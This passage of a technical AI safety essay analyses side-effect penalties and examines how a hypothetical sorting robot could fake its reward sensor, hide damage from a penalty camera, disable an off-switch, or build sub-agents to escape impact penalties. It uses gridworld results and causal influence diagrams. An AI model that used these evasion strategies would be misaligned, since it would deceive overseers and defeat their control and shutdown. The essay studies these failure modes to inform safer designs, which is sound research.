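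The penalty is the difference of 0.9, multiplied by the weight. Attainable utility counts whatever the agent could do next, and faking the sensor was already an option, so the comparison is with a robot that waits briefly and then fakes. Comparing with a robot that never fakes would give a difference of 9.

The penalty is much larger when the robot first gains the means to tamper. Suppose the picture is in a technician's case that is open only for this step. If the robot takes the picture, it can use it on the next step, and its attainable utility is 8.1. If it waits, it loses the chance.

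| Action | Attainable utility after acting | Attainable utility after waiting | Charge before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put up a picture already at hand | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Take a picture from the closing case, with no other way to earn reward | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Take the picture when the robot could sort instead | 8.1 | 6.56 | 1.54 |

In the second row, a weight of about 0.91 is enough to deter the robot from taking and using the picture. Once the robot has the picture, the weight would have to reach 10 to stop it from putting the picture up. A penalty on the agent's own attainable utility therefore discourages acquiring a new way to tamper far more than it discourages using one the agent already has. The third row is less encouraging because honest sorting can earn the same reward in three steps, so the stolen picture only saves time and the penalty covers only the time saved.

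The penalty also applies to honest progress, because each sorted item brings the reward one step closer and so raises the robot's attainable utility compared with waiting. Suppose a permanent picture is unreliable and earns only 0.8 points per step on average. Without a penalty the robot sorts, because sorting is worth 7.29 and the picture 7.2. The penalty subtracts a discounted total of $2.19\lambda$ from sorting for three steps of progress, and $0.64\lambda$ from the picture for one. The robot switches to the picture when the weight $\lambda$ reaches about 0.06 and keeps using it up to about 11. A penalty designed to prevent the agent from gaining power would encourage it to tamper with its sensor because tampering takes fewer steps.

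### The dispute over penalizing the agent's own attainable utility

In 2020 Turner argued for using the agent's own reward as the auxiliary reward, with very capable agents in mind. With a separate auxiliary reward, an agent could become far better at pursuing its own goal without changing its measured ability to earn the auxiliary reward. The sorting robot uses its picture to exploit a small loophole of this kind when the auxiliary rewards concern only the items. Turner reasoned that an agent gains power in order to earn more of its own reward, so a designer should penalize increases in its ability to earn that reward. The agent then can't get better at pursuing its goal without changing the ability that the penalty measures.

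Turner then revised the formula to ignore reward that arrives immediately, penalize only increases in attainable utility, and divide each increase by the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. The first two changes let an agent use up a one-off opportunity without a penalty. If a fake produced reward only at the moment the robot put up the picture, the revised penalty would be zero. He acknowledged that ignoring immediate reward is safe only if an agent that grabs immediate reward is safe.

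Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that if nothing happens by chance and reward depends only on the state, the new scaling makes the penalty's numerator and denominator shrink and grow together. The penalty is then $\lambda/\gamma$ whenever the agent takes the best available action and waiting would have been worse, whatever the action achieves. For the sorting robot, this is $1.11\lambda$ both for putting up the picture and for taking it from the closing case. The scaling removes the heavy penalty for gaining the means to tamper, and the weight needed to deter the robot from taking the picture rises from 0.91 to about 3.8.

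Shah also examined a version with constant scaling in a world that stays still when the agent does nothing. There the penalty amounts to penalizing each state in proportion to the utility the agent can attain from it under its own reward. He concluded that this penalty limits how well the agent does at its goal, much as telling it to settle for a satisfactory result would, and that it doesn't measure power. For an agent with a camera-based reward, a real "sorted" reading and an equally lasting fake one have the same attainable utility, so the penalty penalizes both equally.

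Shah's broader objection was that he didn't know what it would mean to pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make plenty of paperclips this month without adding production capacity. Shah asked whether repairing a broken machine would count as adding capacity. The same question arises when a robot cleans its own camera lens.

Krakovna objected that the agent's reward is usually a poor stand-in for what people want, since otherwise nobody would need an impact penalty. Random rewards have a decent chance of covering the outcomes that matter to people, unlike the agent's own reward. Her example was an AI that earns reward by designing new viruses. If a pandemic made no difference to the AI's future reward, the penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks but not from letting a virus escape. She also expected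 the agent either to do nothing or simply to maximize its reward, depending on the penalty's weight, because the penalty directly opposes the task.

Her argument is stronger when the reward comes from a sensor. Under the sorting robot's observed reward, neither a broken vase nor the true state of the items behind the picture affects attainable utility. Turner agreed that the proposal would do poorly on ordinary side effects and had not been thoroughly tested. He later accepted that the equations did not work as well as he had hoped, but still thought they closed some loopholes. The equations also don't rule out an agent building a sub-agent that neutralizes the penalty.

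### Decreases, differences and the off-switch

The designer of a penalty chooses which rewards it uses and, separately, whether it applies to gains in attainable utility. Turner and colleagues penalized gains because of shutdown, although nobody objects to an agent becoming better able to do the right thing. An agent that has been switched off can't earn reward, so if it is about to be shut down, disabling the off-switch raises its attainable utility under almost every reward function. A penalty on decreases alone doesn't discourage this.

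Both research groups tested this in the off-switch gridworld, where the agent has two steps to disable the switch. Turner and colleagues compared the full penalty, which counts both increases and decreases in attainable utility, with a version that counts only decreases. Krakovna and colleagues made the same comparison for both attainable utility and relative reachability, using the inaction baseline.

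| Penalty | Turner and colleagues | Krakovna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, any difference | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | Disabled it | Disabled it |
| Relative reachability, any difference | Not tested | Left the switch alone |
| Relative reachability, decreases only | Disabled it | Disabled it |

Two separate implementations agree, which makes the result fairly convincing for this environment. The result did not hold in another gridworld, from the suite by Leike and colleagues, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode.

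The difference penalty also has to be computed far enough ahead. Turner and colleagues consider a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is still on. If the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, disabling it now is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and waiting one step first is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the penalty is 1 for any discount factor. Comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250 at their usual setting of $\gamma = 0.996$. A version of their agent that compared only one step ahead disabled the switch at penalty weights up to 1. The full version measured attainable utility after several forecast steps of inaction, when it was too late to disable the switch.

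The small penalty of 1 arises for the same reason as the sorting robot's penalty of 0.9, but a longer forecast doesn't increase the penalty for using the picture. However long the robot waits, the picture is still at hand, and faking is still one step away. Forecasts of inaction increase the penalty for tampering only when the opportunity to tamper would disappear during the wait.

A scheduled repair is a closer parallel to the off-switch. Suppose a technician is about to fit a permanent guard that keeps pictures off the lens, and the robot can stop her by blocking the door. With the robot's own reward as the auxiliary reward, its attainable utility would be 7.29 after the repair, from honest sorting, but stays at 9 if it blocks her. A difference penalty with a long enough forecast penalizes blocking her by 1.71 times the weight, whereas a decrease-only penalty is zero. The result from the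 off-switch experiments should carry over to this case, although nobody has tested it on a sensor.

The penalty is much smaller with random auxiliary rewards. Blocking the technician preserves the eight covered-lens states that the guard would remove, but this raises the average attainable utility by only 0.05. Shutdown removes all attainable utility, so preventing it incurs a large penalty under nearly any auxiliary reward. Repairing one camera affects few of an agent's goals, so preventing the repair can incur almost no penalty.

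Under random rewards, the permanent picture and sorting both reduce what the robot can reach, so each gets the same penalty whether the penalty counts only decreases or all differences. Penalizing gains matters when tampering gives the robot new abilities, but Krakovna and colleagues say it also makes it harder for the agent to bring about desirable change. If the technician offered the robot a better camera for one step only, and the auxiliary rewards needed a camera, accepting would raise the robot's attainable utility and incur a penalty.

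### A single learned reward in the Game of Life

Assigning random rewards to every state is impractical in a large world because the agent would have to learn how to pursue each reward function. The 2020 paper describes a method that needs less computation, tested in SafeLife, the Game of Life benchmark. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress the agent's observations from those steps into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain, then trained on the task with the penalty.

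On levels where spawners keep producing new life, the penalized agent earned 11% more reward than an ordinary PPO agent and caused 61% fewer side effects. On an easier building task without spawners, the penalty cut side effects by about 72%. It was less effective when the agent had to remove patterns, where it cut side effects by only about a quarter. On building levels with more fragile patterns, it cut them by 37%, and the agent earned less reward than the ordinary one.

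The method was also sensitive to its settings. On the easier building task, the agent earned 30.9 points with a final weight of 0.1, 12.1 points with a weight of 0.5, and none with a weight of 5. Using eight auxiliary rewards instead of one reduced its reward to 0.2 points, whereas more auxiliary rewards had helped in the gridworld.

The paper suggests that one auxiliary reward can be enough because destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for many goals. Putting a picture over a lens may not affect so many. The network is also unlikely to learn to represent a sensor's condition unless that condition varies in the views it is trained on. If the sorting robot never covered its lens during the random phase, the auxiliary reward might not respond to the picture. The experiments didn't test this, since the agents in SafeLife had no sensor to fake.

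An attainable-utility penalty may also miss tampering when the sensor is far from the agent. In a 2021 addition to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner wrote that side effects change an agent's attainable utilities when it physically interacts with nearby objects, but need not when the effects are far away. A robot that covers the camera in front of it might lose some ability to earn auxiliary rewards, while a software agent that alters a sensor log on a distant server may lose none.

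## Tampering with the penalty itself

A side-effect penalty depends on a measurement of the agent's impact, and an agent may be able to falsify that measurement just as it can falsify its reward. If the agent's true impact is $I$ and it can make the penalty program record a smaller figure $\hat I$, its penalty falls by $\lambda(I - \hat I)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. A higher $\lambda$ therefore strengthens the incentive to hide impact.

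Stuart Armstrong's definition of wireheading in *Defining AI wireheading* is broad enough to include tampering with the penalty. By his definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel for measuring that goal so that the channel no longer measures it. Low impact is one of the designer's goals, and the penalty's sensor is a narrow channel for measuring it.

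### One camera for reward and penalty

Suppose the sorting robot's reward program and penalty program both use the same camera image, taken at the end of the task. The penalty is the share of four features that differ from the untouched room: the three items and a vase. The camera can't record its own lens, so the lens is not on the list. Sorting earns 10 points, and knocking over the vase to save time earns 1 more. The picture shows sorted items and an intact vase, and it slips one time in ten. (The results for this robot are again calculations, not experiments.)

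Using the picture instead of sorting no longer reduces the penalty relative to the reward. When the picture stays up, the reward program gives 10 points and the penalty program counts three changed items. When it slips, the robot gets neither reward nor penalty. The expected total from using the picture is therefore $0.9(10 - 0.75\lambda)$, nine-tenths of the total for careful sorting, so the robot has no reason to skip the sorting.

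However, the picture can now hide damage. The robot can put it up first, then sort behind it and knock over the vase. The measured impact is 0.75 if the picture stays up and 1 if it slips, an average of 0.775. This plan is worth $11 - 0.775\lambda$, compared with $10 - 0.75\lambda$ for careful sorting. It is the best plan at every weight $\lambda$ up to about 14.2. Without the picture, the robot would sort carefully at weights from 4 to 13.3.

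A designer might use a separate camera for the penalty. The table compares the shared camera with a second camera that records the room but not the first camera's lens, and with one that records both. In the last case, the first camera's lens is a fifth feature.

| Plan | Observed reward | Impact, shared camera | Impact, second camera without lens in view | Impact, second camera with lens in view |
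|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort carefully | 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Sort and break the vase | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Use the picture, no sorting | 9 | 0.675 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sort and break the vase behind the picture | 11 | 0.775 | 1 | 1 |

With the lens out of view, the robot sorts and breaks the vase at penalty weights below 2, and uses the picture instead of sorting at every higher weight. With the lens in view, it switches to the picture at 3.3 and stops using it at 45. The robot conceals damage when the camera is shared and fakes the job when there is an accurate second camera. It doesn't sort carefully at any weight in any of the three arrangements.

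The robot could also cover the second camera with a photograph of the untouched room. If the photograph never slipped, the robot could sort, break the vase and keep all 11 points at any penalty weight. A designer who started with a very high weight would find the robot already active, with a full reward and no recorded impact, and might conclude that the penalty was working.

Pointing the cameras at each other gives limited protection. If the program applies the penalty at every step, covering one lens shows up in the other camera's image. But the robot can cover the other camera on the next step, after which neither image shows a change, so it is penalized for one changed feature for one step.

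### Armstrong's swap argument

An agent could also defeat a penalty by controlling everything it will observe in future. This was the basis of Armstrong's objection to the first attainable-utility penalty, which Turner proposed in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. That version used as auxiliary rewards all computable functions that give a score from 0 to 1 to a history, meaning a sequence of the agent's own actions and observations. The penalty for an action was

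$$\sum_u 2^{-\ell(u)}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(h_{\text{inaction}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(h_{\text{action}})\big]\Big|$$

where

- $u$ runs over the scoring functions, and $\ell(u)$ is the length of the program for $u$, so simple functions count most;
- $Q_u$ is the attainable utility under $u$;
- $h_{\text{action}}$ is the history in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing for the rest of the planning period;
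- $h_{\text{inaction}}$ is the history in which it does nothing at that step either.

Turner scaled the penalty by the impact of making one paperclip. Since no history scores above 1, the agent would never choose a plan with a scaled penalty above 1.

Armstrong first raised the problem in a comment on Turner's post, which was published under the username TurnTrout. He compared two actions. The default action was equivalent to switching off the agent's observations for an hour. The other was to build and release a second agent, called a sub-agent, that would kill all humans and replace them with robots that behaved as the humans would have. In September 2018 he made the argument more formal.

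1. Besides doing nothing, the agent has two special actions. The action $a_{\text{null}}$ has no effect at all. The action $a_{\text{sub}}$ creates a powerful sub-agent if the agent takes it on the first turn, and has no effect later.
2. The sub-agent ensures that the agent's future observations have the same probabilities as they would after $a_{\text{null}}$ or after doing nothing. Otherwise it pursues the agent's goal without restriction.
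3. Let $\sigma$ be the operation that swaps $a_{\text{sub}}$ and $a_{\text{null}}$ whenever either appears as the first action in a history.
4. Every scoring function $u$ then has a partner $u \circ \sigma$, which gives a history the score that $u$ gives its swapped version. The partner's program is about as long, so both have about the same weight in the penalty.
5. Because the two actions lead to the same observations, the agent can score as much under $u$ after $a_{\text{sub}}$ as it can under the partner after $a_{\text{null}}$. The same holds for the terms that describe inaction.

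For example, a function that gives a point for taking $a_{\text{sub}}$ and then observing a red light might be paired with one that gives a point for taking $a_{\text{null}}$ and then observing the same light. Adding up all such pairs gives the two actions about the same penalty, although one is nearly as disruptive as possible and the other does nothing.

The argument depends on defining the scoring functions over histories. If a change in the world never alters the agent's observations, it can affect a score only through the record of the agent's action, and the swap exchanges those records. Armstrong also has to assume that a sub-agent could control the observations this completely.

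He acknowledged a "slight cheat", since the agent's own goal is also a function of histories. If the goal is the agent's best guess at the number of paperclips in the world, the guess rises when the agent knows it has released a sub-agent that makes paperclips. The swap pairs this guess with one that includes those paperclips after $a_{\text{null}}$. The penalty gives the two guesses similar weights, even though only one is accurate.

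Armstrong's remedy was to use functions that measure large changes in the world itself. He noted that this was almost the same as his "twenty billion questions" proposal, in which someone selects the variables to protect. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. If she is right, any useful penalty requires a similar choice about what to protect.

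Armstrong also described the opposite error, in which a trivial action gets a large penalty. Suppose an agent switches on a scrambler that rearranges its commands according to a known rule. Nothing else changes, and the agent can compensate by choosing different commands. But the command for "do nothing" now produces some other action, which makes the comparison with inaction inaccurate. Turner replied that the penalty should be high, since the action interferes with the agent's programmed way of doing nothing. Armstrong didn't consider the error dangerous, because overestimating an impact would not normally cause bad behaviour.

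### Intent verification

Turner's post had already listed this kind of deception as "observational wireheading", and he credited Daniel Demski with suggesting it earlier. He described an agent that builds a device to detect which utility function the agent is pursuing and display suitable observations, so that the measured attainable utilities stay the same. The post also listed setting up events in advance to offset a later penalty, delaying effects until after the planning period, and hiding effects from people so that they don't react.

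A commenter on the same page suggested another trick, in which an agent that needs 100 steps to seize control first builds a device that delays it by one step each time it acts. Acting then brings the agent no closer to control than waiting does, so the steps of the plan have no measured impact, but the agent still seizes control later.

Turner proposed intent verification to counter such tricks. An agent pursuing a goal should take only actions that make the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. The designer therefore adds a penalty of 1.01 to every other action, which is enough to rule it out because the agent's utility can't exceed 1. Turner argued that setting up a device to get around the penalty would involve many of these penalized actions.

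This version requires the designer to divide behaviour into small actions. An action as large as going to the store and buying food could be useful overall and still include a deceptive step. Turner suggested that, in that case, the agent be allowed only to take the action that best serves the goal or to do nothing. The agent could not choose to build a deceptive sub-agent, because seizing control directly would be more effective, and the ordinary penalty would rule out seizing control.

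For the sorting robot, intent verification would protect the penalty's camera but not the reward's. Covering the penalty's camera does not increase the observed reward, so the robot would incur the extra penalty, which is scaled up to exceed the 11 points it can earn. But putting up the picture just before the reward program takes its image earns 9 points, while waiting earns none. This action passes the test because the agent's goal is the observed reward, not the intended task.

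With a shared camera, the result depends on how reliably the robot sorts. If honest sorting always succeeds, adding the picture brings the extra penalty without increasing the reward. If items sometimes fall out of place, the picture protects the robot from losing its reward. The picture then passes the test and also hides the broken vase.

### Can a cautious agent pass the test?

Armstrong asked how intent verification could distinguish an agent that limits its impact honestly from one that releases a deceptive sub-agent. Both do less for the goal than an unrestricted agent would. Armstrong argued that if a designer divides any such plan into small enough actions, some of them will reduce the agent's ability to achieve its goal. For instance, a coffee-making robot that takes care not to crush a baby makes coffee less efficiently.

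Turner replied that the test compares each action with doing nothing, not with the best possible plan. Making one paperclip is better than making none, and a robot that crushed a baby might be shut off. Armstrong answered that if crushing the baby leads to shutdown, avoiding the baby is the best way to make coffee, so the example doesn't show that a less than optimal action can pass.

He then described a paperclip machine that asks how many paperclips the agent wants. The agent orders one, and the machine asks it to confirm that it doesn't want more. A low-impact agent should confirm, but confirming reduces the number of paperclips it could still obtain, so a strict test would forbid it. A designer could relax the test, but would then need another way to exclude steps whose only purpose is to get around the penalty.

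Another commenter pointed out that the test can also encourage delay. If an agent can carry out a plan equally well now or later, starting now is no better than waiting, so the agent must wait until the last possible moment. Turner accepted this for fully predictable worlds but thought such situations would be uncommon. In the sorting robot's ten-step episode, where the program takes its reward image at the end of step 5, the robot could not start sorting until step 3 or put up the picture until step 5.

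Turner said it was an open question how often moderate, low-impact plans would pass. He and Armstrong agreed to continue in private, and the public exchange on this point ended without a resolution. The attainable-utility formula that Turner and colleagues published in 2019 has no intent verification term. In a later discussion with Krakovna, Turner accepted that an agent could avoid the random-reward penalty by using a "delusion box" to keep its auxiliary utilities constant.

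### The red button and the one-way door

In 2020 Armstrong showed that a sub-agent could defeat the penalty without falsifying any observations. His post *Appendix* describes a robot that earns reward by reaching a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Squares along the way would give it the power to teleport, and the penalty discourages it from approaching them. If the penalty's weight is high enough, the robot zigzags along the corridor to keep its distance. But it can also build a sub-agent and do nothing while the sub-agent walks to the nearest teleportation square and teleports to the button.

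*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) works through a second gridworld in more detail. The agent earns reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button. A one-way door stands just before the button, so a robot that goes through cannot come back. The only auxiliary reward is for the first time any robot steps on a red button elsewhere. If the agent is $k$ moves from the red button, its attainable utility is $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the attainable utility is 0.43 at the agent's starting position, eight moves away, and would be 0.9 at one move away.

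Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty is always zero when the agent does nothing, so if the agent can build a sub-agent without penalty, it can avoid all later penalties by staying idle. While it is building, its quickest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there itself, so its attainable utility doesn't change. It programs the sub-agent to do nothing for two turns before acting freely, so that switching the sub-agent on doesn't change the agent's attainable utility either.

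Forecasting what would happen if the agent stayed inactive closes part of this loophole. An idle agent behaves exactly as the forecast assumes, so the sub-agent can't wait for reality to differ from the forecast before acting freely. In Armstrong's analysis, this is equivalent to the ordinary inaction baseline from the moment the sub-agent exists.

An agent can also use a sub-agent to get around the penalty with that baseline. If the penalty covers only gains in attainable utility, an agent acting alone has to take a long, winding corridor to stay at least eight moves from the red button. A sub-agent can take the short route past the button, because the penalty depends on how quickly the original agent could get the button pressed. This works only if the original agent gives up control of the sub-agent. If it could shout "go south!" and the sub-agent would obey, the original agent's attainable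 utility would rise as the sub-agent approached the button.

The sub-agent is still partly restricted. If the short route led directly over the red button, the original agent could get the button pressed just by waiting, so its attainable utility would rise and the penalty would apply. The penalty was meant to stop the agent from gaining the *ability* to press the button, but with a sub-agent it only stops the button from being pressed.

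| Penalty | Does a sub-agent help the agent escape it? |
|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, no forecasts | Yes, because the original agent can stay idle |
| Inaction, gains only | Yes, if the original agent gives up control |
| Inaction, losses only | No |
| Inaction, any difference | Probably, but the sub-agent must satisfy more conditions |

Penalties on losses are harder to evade because the original agent has to keep its abilities. If it gives its only legs to an independent sub-agent, it can no longer reach the red button, and the penalty applies. Armstrong concluded that sub-agents do much more to undermine attainable utility, which is meant to limit power, than relative reachability, which is meant to keep states within reach.

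A sub-agent isn't necessary, since the agent can also restrict its own future actions. If it could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could walk straight past the red button without becoming able to press it. In both cases, the agent keeps its measured ability low by ruling out actions it never intended to take.

The sorting robot could use a small machine in the same way. When its auxiliary rewards were split evenly between arrangements of the items and photographs of parcels, it had no reason to use a permanent picture. But it could add an arm that removes the picture if the robot tries to photograph a parcel. The robot never tries, so the picture stays up, yet all its auxiliary rewards remain attainable. If building the arm has no impact of its own, the robot now fakes the sorting at every weight above about 5.1.

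### Would the agent have a reason to build it?

In February 2020, Turner responded by making the agent's own reward the auxiliary reward. A sub-agent could then keep the penalty at zero only by stopping the original agent from becoming better able to earn that reward. Turner asked why an agent would build a sub-agent that held it back, but conceded that it might do so to smooth out small changes in attainable utility that would otherwise add to the penalty.

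Armstrong replied with a construction that Turner credited to the commenter Ofer. The agent spends $N$ turns building a sub-agent. If the agent finishes on time, the sub-agent restrains the agent for one turn and then maximizes the reward. If the agent finishes one turn late, the sub-agent starts maximizing immediately. Continuing to build is therefore worth the same as pausing for a turn, so building has no measured impact. Once the sub-agent is running, the original agent does nothing and avoids further penalty.

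This answers Turner's question in worlds where the reward doesn't depend on who does the work. The blue button gives the same reward whichever robot steps on it, as would the sorting robot's camera whoever put up the picture. Turner broadly agreed that an agent able to restrict its own future actions could undermine the penalty, and wondered whether some other design would remove the incentive. The problem had survived several revisions, which he took as weak evidence that it was hard. Armstrong worked out his cases on paper and did not train agents on them.

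### Sensor readings and world models

Penalties differ in how much they depend on sensor readings and how much on a model's predictions. A starting-state baseline can use a stored reading, but an inaction baseline always needs a model to predict what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, because sensors can only measure the actual state.

| Penalty | Main inputs | How an agent could corrupt or evade it | What it needs |
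|---|---|---|---|
| Changed features, starting-state baseline | Current and stored readings | Cover a sensor or overwrite the stored reading | Sensors and storage that the agent can't alter |
| Changed features, inaction baseline | Current readings and a model of the untouched world | Cover a sensor or distort the model's training data | Protected sensors and an independently tested model |
| Relative reachability | An estimate of the current state and a model of what the agent can reach | Distort either one | A state description that includes the sensors, and reliable data on what is reachable |
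| Attainable utility over histories | A model of future observations | Control the observations | Auxiliary rewards tied to the world |
| Attainable utility over states | A model of the agent's future abilities | Restrict its own actions or delegate to a sub-agent | A way to count effects that the agent delegates |

A model helps most if the program computes the penalty from predicted consequences before the agent acts. The sorting robot would predict both the covered lens and the broken vase, so the picture could not hide the damage from the penalty. But an accurate model, like an accurate second camera, gives the robot a reason to fake the sorting.

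The model also has to stay accurate after the robot covers the lens. If the model keeps learning from the camera, it may start to treat the picture as the true state of the room and use that to predict the effects of later actions. Freezing the model before deployment would prevent this, but would also stop it from learning about real changes.

Lindner and colleagues note that an advanced system might benefit from changing its feature representation to make better predictions. The designer would then lose control over how detailed the features are. If the new representation treated covered and uncovered lenses as the same state, the penalty would no longer count covering a lens with a picture as a change. They advise against limiting an agent's ability to predict, because it needs that ability to avoid side effects.

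Better predictions would not prevent the sub-agent from evading the penalty in Armstrong's gridworld, because the model there is already correct that the agent could not get the red button pressed any sooner. A penalty on chosen world variables with an inaction baseline avoids this problem, since a change to a chosen variable incurs the same penalty whether the agent or its sub-agent causes it. The designer then has to choose the right variables, including the condition of every sensor that the reward or the penalty uses.

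## What causal influence diagrams show about penalized tampering

The variables a penalty needs to cover depend on how the agent's actions lead to its reward. A causal influence diagram shows these connections without numerical values for rewards or penalties, so a designer can draw one before she knows how much reward a faked sensor reading would produce. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives cannot be inferred without a causal model.

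### Nodes, arrows and paths

The diagrams have three types of node:

- A square decision node stands for something the agent chooses.
- A round chance node stands for any other feature of the world, such as the position of an object.
- A diamond-shaped utility node holds a number that counts towards the agent's total. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of these numbers.

A solid arrow means one variable may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and an action can affect a variable only if a directed path leads from the action to the variable.

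The sorting robot needs five nodes. Its plan is the decision $D$. The items are $S$, the condition of the lens is $\Theta$, the camera's image is $O$, and the observed reward is $R$. Two paths lead from the plan to the reward:

$$D \to S \to O \to R \qquad\text{and}\qquad D \to \Theta \to O \to R$$

The robot can earn reward through $S$ by sorting or through $\Theta$ by covering the lens. It steers by other sensors, so the diagram has no dotted arrow from this camera's image to the robot's decision.

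### The path criterion and its limits

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable changes the agent's own utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this exact with a thought experiment. Take the agent's best plan and leave everything as it is except one variable, $X$. Give $X$ the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some other action, $d$. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some such change alters the expected total:

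$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

where

- $U$ is the sum of the utility nodes;
- $X_d$ is the value $X$ would take under action $d$;
- $U_{X_d}$ is the total if $X$ took that value and the agent otherwise kept to its plan.

Both expectations also take into account whatever the agent observes before it chooses.

A diagram can have this incentive on $X$ only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Without such a path, either the agent can't affect $X$ or $X$ can't affect the total, so the thought experiment never changes the total. If the path exists, at least one set of numbers produces the incentive, though others may not. For instance, suppose every variable on the path copies the one before it, so that choosing 1 earns 1 point and choosing 0 earns nothing. If the agent chooses 1 and $X$ is then set to 0, the agent loses its point.

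An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if it can influence that variable and would benefit from doing so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that an older definition gave a chess program an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so. If a designer sealed the sorting robot's lens behind glass that the robot couldn't reach, the arrow from $D$ to $\Theta$ would disappear, and so would any instrumental control incentive on the lens. But Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting a reward process to work indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences.

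A path does not prove that an incentive exists. The unpenalized sorting robot shows why. Its diagram contains a path through the lens, but its best plan is to sort, for 10 points. Suppose the lens were covered and everything else stayed the same. The camera would record the picture of sorted items or, when the picture slipped, the sorted items behind it. The reward would still be 10, so the robot has no instrumental control incentive on the lens. (This calculation and the others below for the robot apply the published definitions and do not report experiments.)

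The criterion also can't measure how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives*. Carey (2024) adds in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when a diagram allows it. A designer with detailed data may be able to calculate the agent's behaviour directly, and then the criterion adds little. It is most useful when she knows what affects what but not by how much.

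The definition assumes a single decision, but most agents make many. In Carey's example, a lock opens with the code 9-9, so an agent has a reason to control the second digit only if it entered 9 first. Similarly, the sorting robot can use a picture on the next step only if it took one from the technician's case on this step. We can still rule out incentives in these cases by treating every decision but one as a chance node. If no path runs from the remaining decision through the variable to utility, that decision creates no incentive to control the variable, whatever the agent does at the others.

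### Sensor tampering as a diagram

Everitt and colleagues built their model of sensor tampering around a variable for the link between the world and the agent's observations, which they write $\Theta^O$. At step $t$, the observation is

$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t)$$

where $S_t$ describes the features of the world that matter for the task. The reward program receives the observation and never the state itself. An agent that acts at step 1 can therefore raise its reward at step 2 along the path

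$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

where $A_1$ is the action. From this path, Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have a reason to tamper with its sensors.

In the diamonds gridworld, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, and $\Theta^O$ records which parts of the view contain them. Pushing the one real diamond into the goal changes the state $S$ instead. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and adding a fifth fake removes all the fakes, so it does best by stopping at four.

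If the agent and the reward program share a camera, turning the camera also changes $\Theta^O$, but harmlessly. The diagram doesn't show which values of $\Theta^O$ the designer intended. The path criterion therefore identifies a variable through which an agent could tamper, and the designer has to decide which of its values are acceptable.

A shared camera also gives the agent some reason to keep its view clear, which appears in the diagram as a path through its next action:

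$$O_t \to A_t \to R_{t+1}$$

In the tampering model, the agent has two reasons to influence its observations. It can make them more informative for its decisions, and it can use them to raise its reward directly, through the arrow from $O_t$ to $R_t$. If observations affected reward only through the agent's decisions, it would have only the first reason.

### Adding a penalty node

None of these diagrams of sensor tampering includes a side-effect penalty, but one is easy to add as a second utility node, $P$, with the value $-\lambda d$. The agent then maximizes the expected sum of $R$ and $P$. How the penalty affects the incentive to tamper depends on which variables have arrows into $P$.

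Suppose first that the penalty depends on the items but not on the lens. This adds the path $D \to S \to P$, so sorting now incurs a penalty. No path leads from $\Theta$ to $P$, so the penalty does not discourage tampering.

If the penalty also depends on the lens, a second path runs through the lens variable:

$$D \to \Theta \to O \to R \qquad\text{and}\qquad D \to \Theta \to P$$

Covering the lens increases the robot's total reward through the path to $R$ and decreases it through the path to $P$. The diagram is the same at every positive penalty weight, but the robot's choice depends on the weight. If impact is measured as the share of features changed (0.25 for the picture and 0.75 for sorting), the robot tampers only at weights from 2 to 36.

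The table shows the thought experiment behind the control incentive, in which we take the robot's best plan, switch the lens from clear to covered or from covered to clear, and leave everything else unchanged.

| Variables in the penalty | Weight | Best plan | Total | Total with only the lens switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Sort | 10 | 10 |
| Items only | 0.5 | Sort | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Items only | 4 | Cover the lens | 9 | 0 |
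| Items and lens | 1 | Sort | 9.25 | 9 |
| Items and lens | 4 | Cover the lens | 8 | 0 |
| Items and lens | 40 | Do nothing | 0 | −1 |

With no penalty, the robot has no instrumental control incentive on the lens. A penalty on the items alone can create one, even though it doesn't depend on the lens, because at a weight of 4 it penalizes sorting so heavily that the robot relies on the picture. When the penalty also depends on the lens, the robot has a control incentive at all three weights shown. At weights of 1 and 40 the incentive is to keep the lens clear, and at 4 it is to keep it covered. An instrumental control incentive on a sensor therefore doesn't prove tampering, since the incentive may be to leave the sensor alone.

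Adding a penalty node and its arrows leaves every existing arrow in place, so a penalty of this form can't remove the path from the decision through the lens to the reward, however high the penalty's weight. The path criterion can't rule out a control incentive on the lens as long as the penalized robot can reach the lens and earns reward from the camera. Removing the path requires a different reward or a sensor the agent can't influence.

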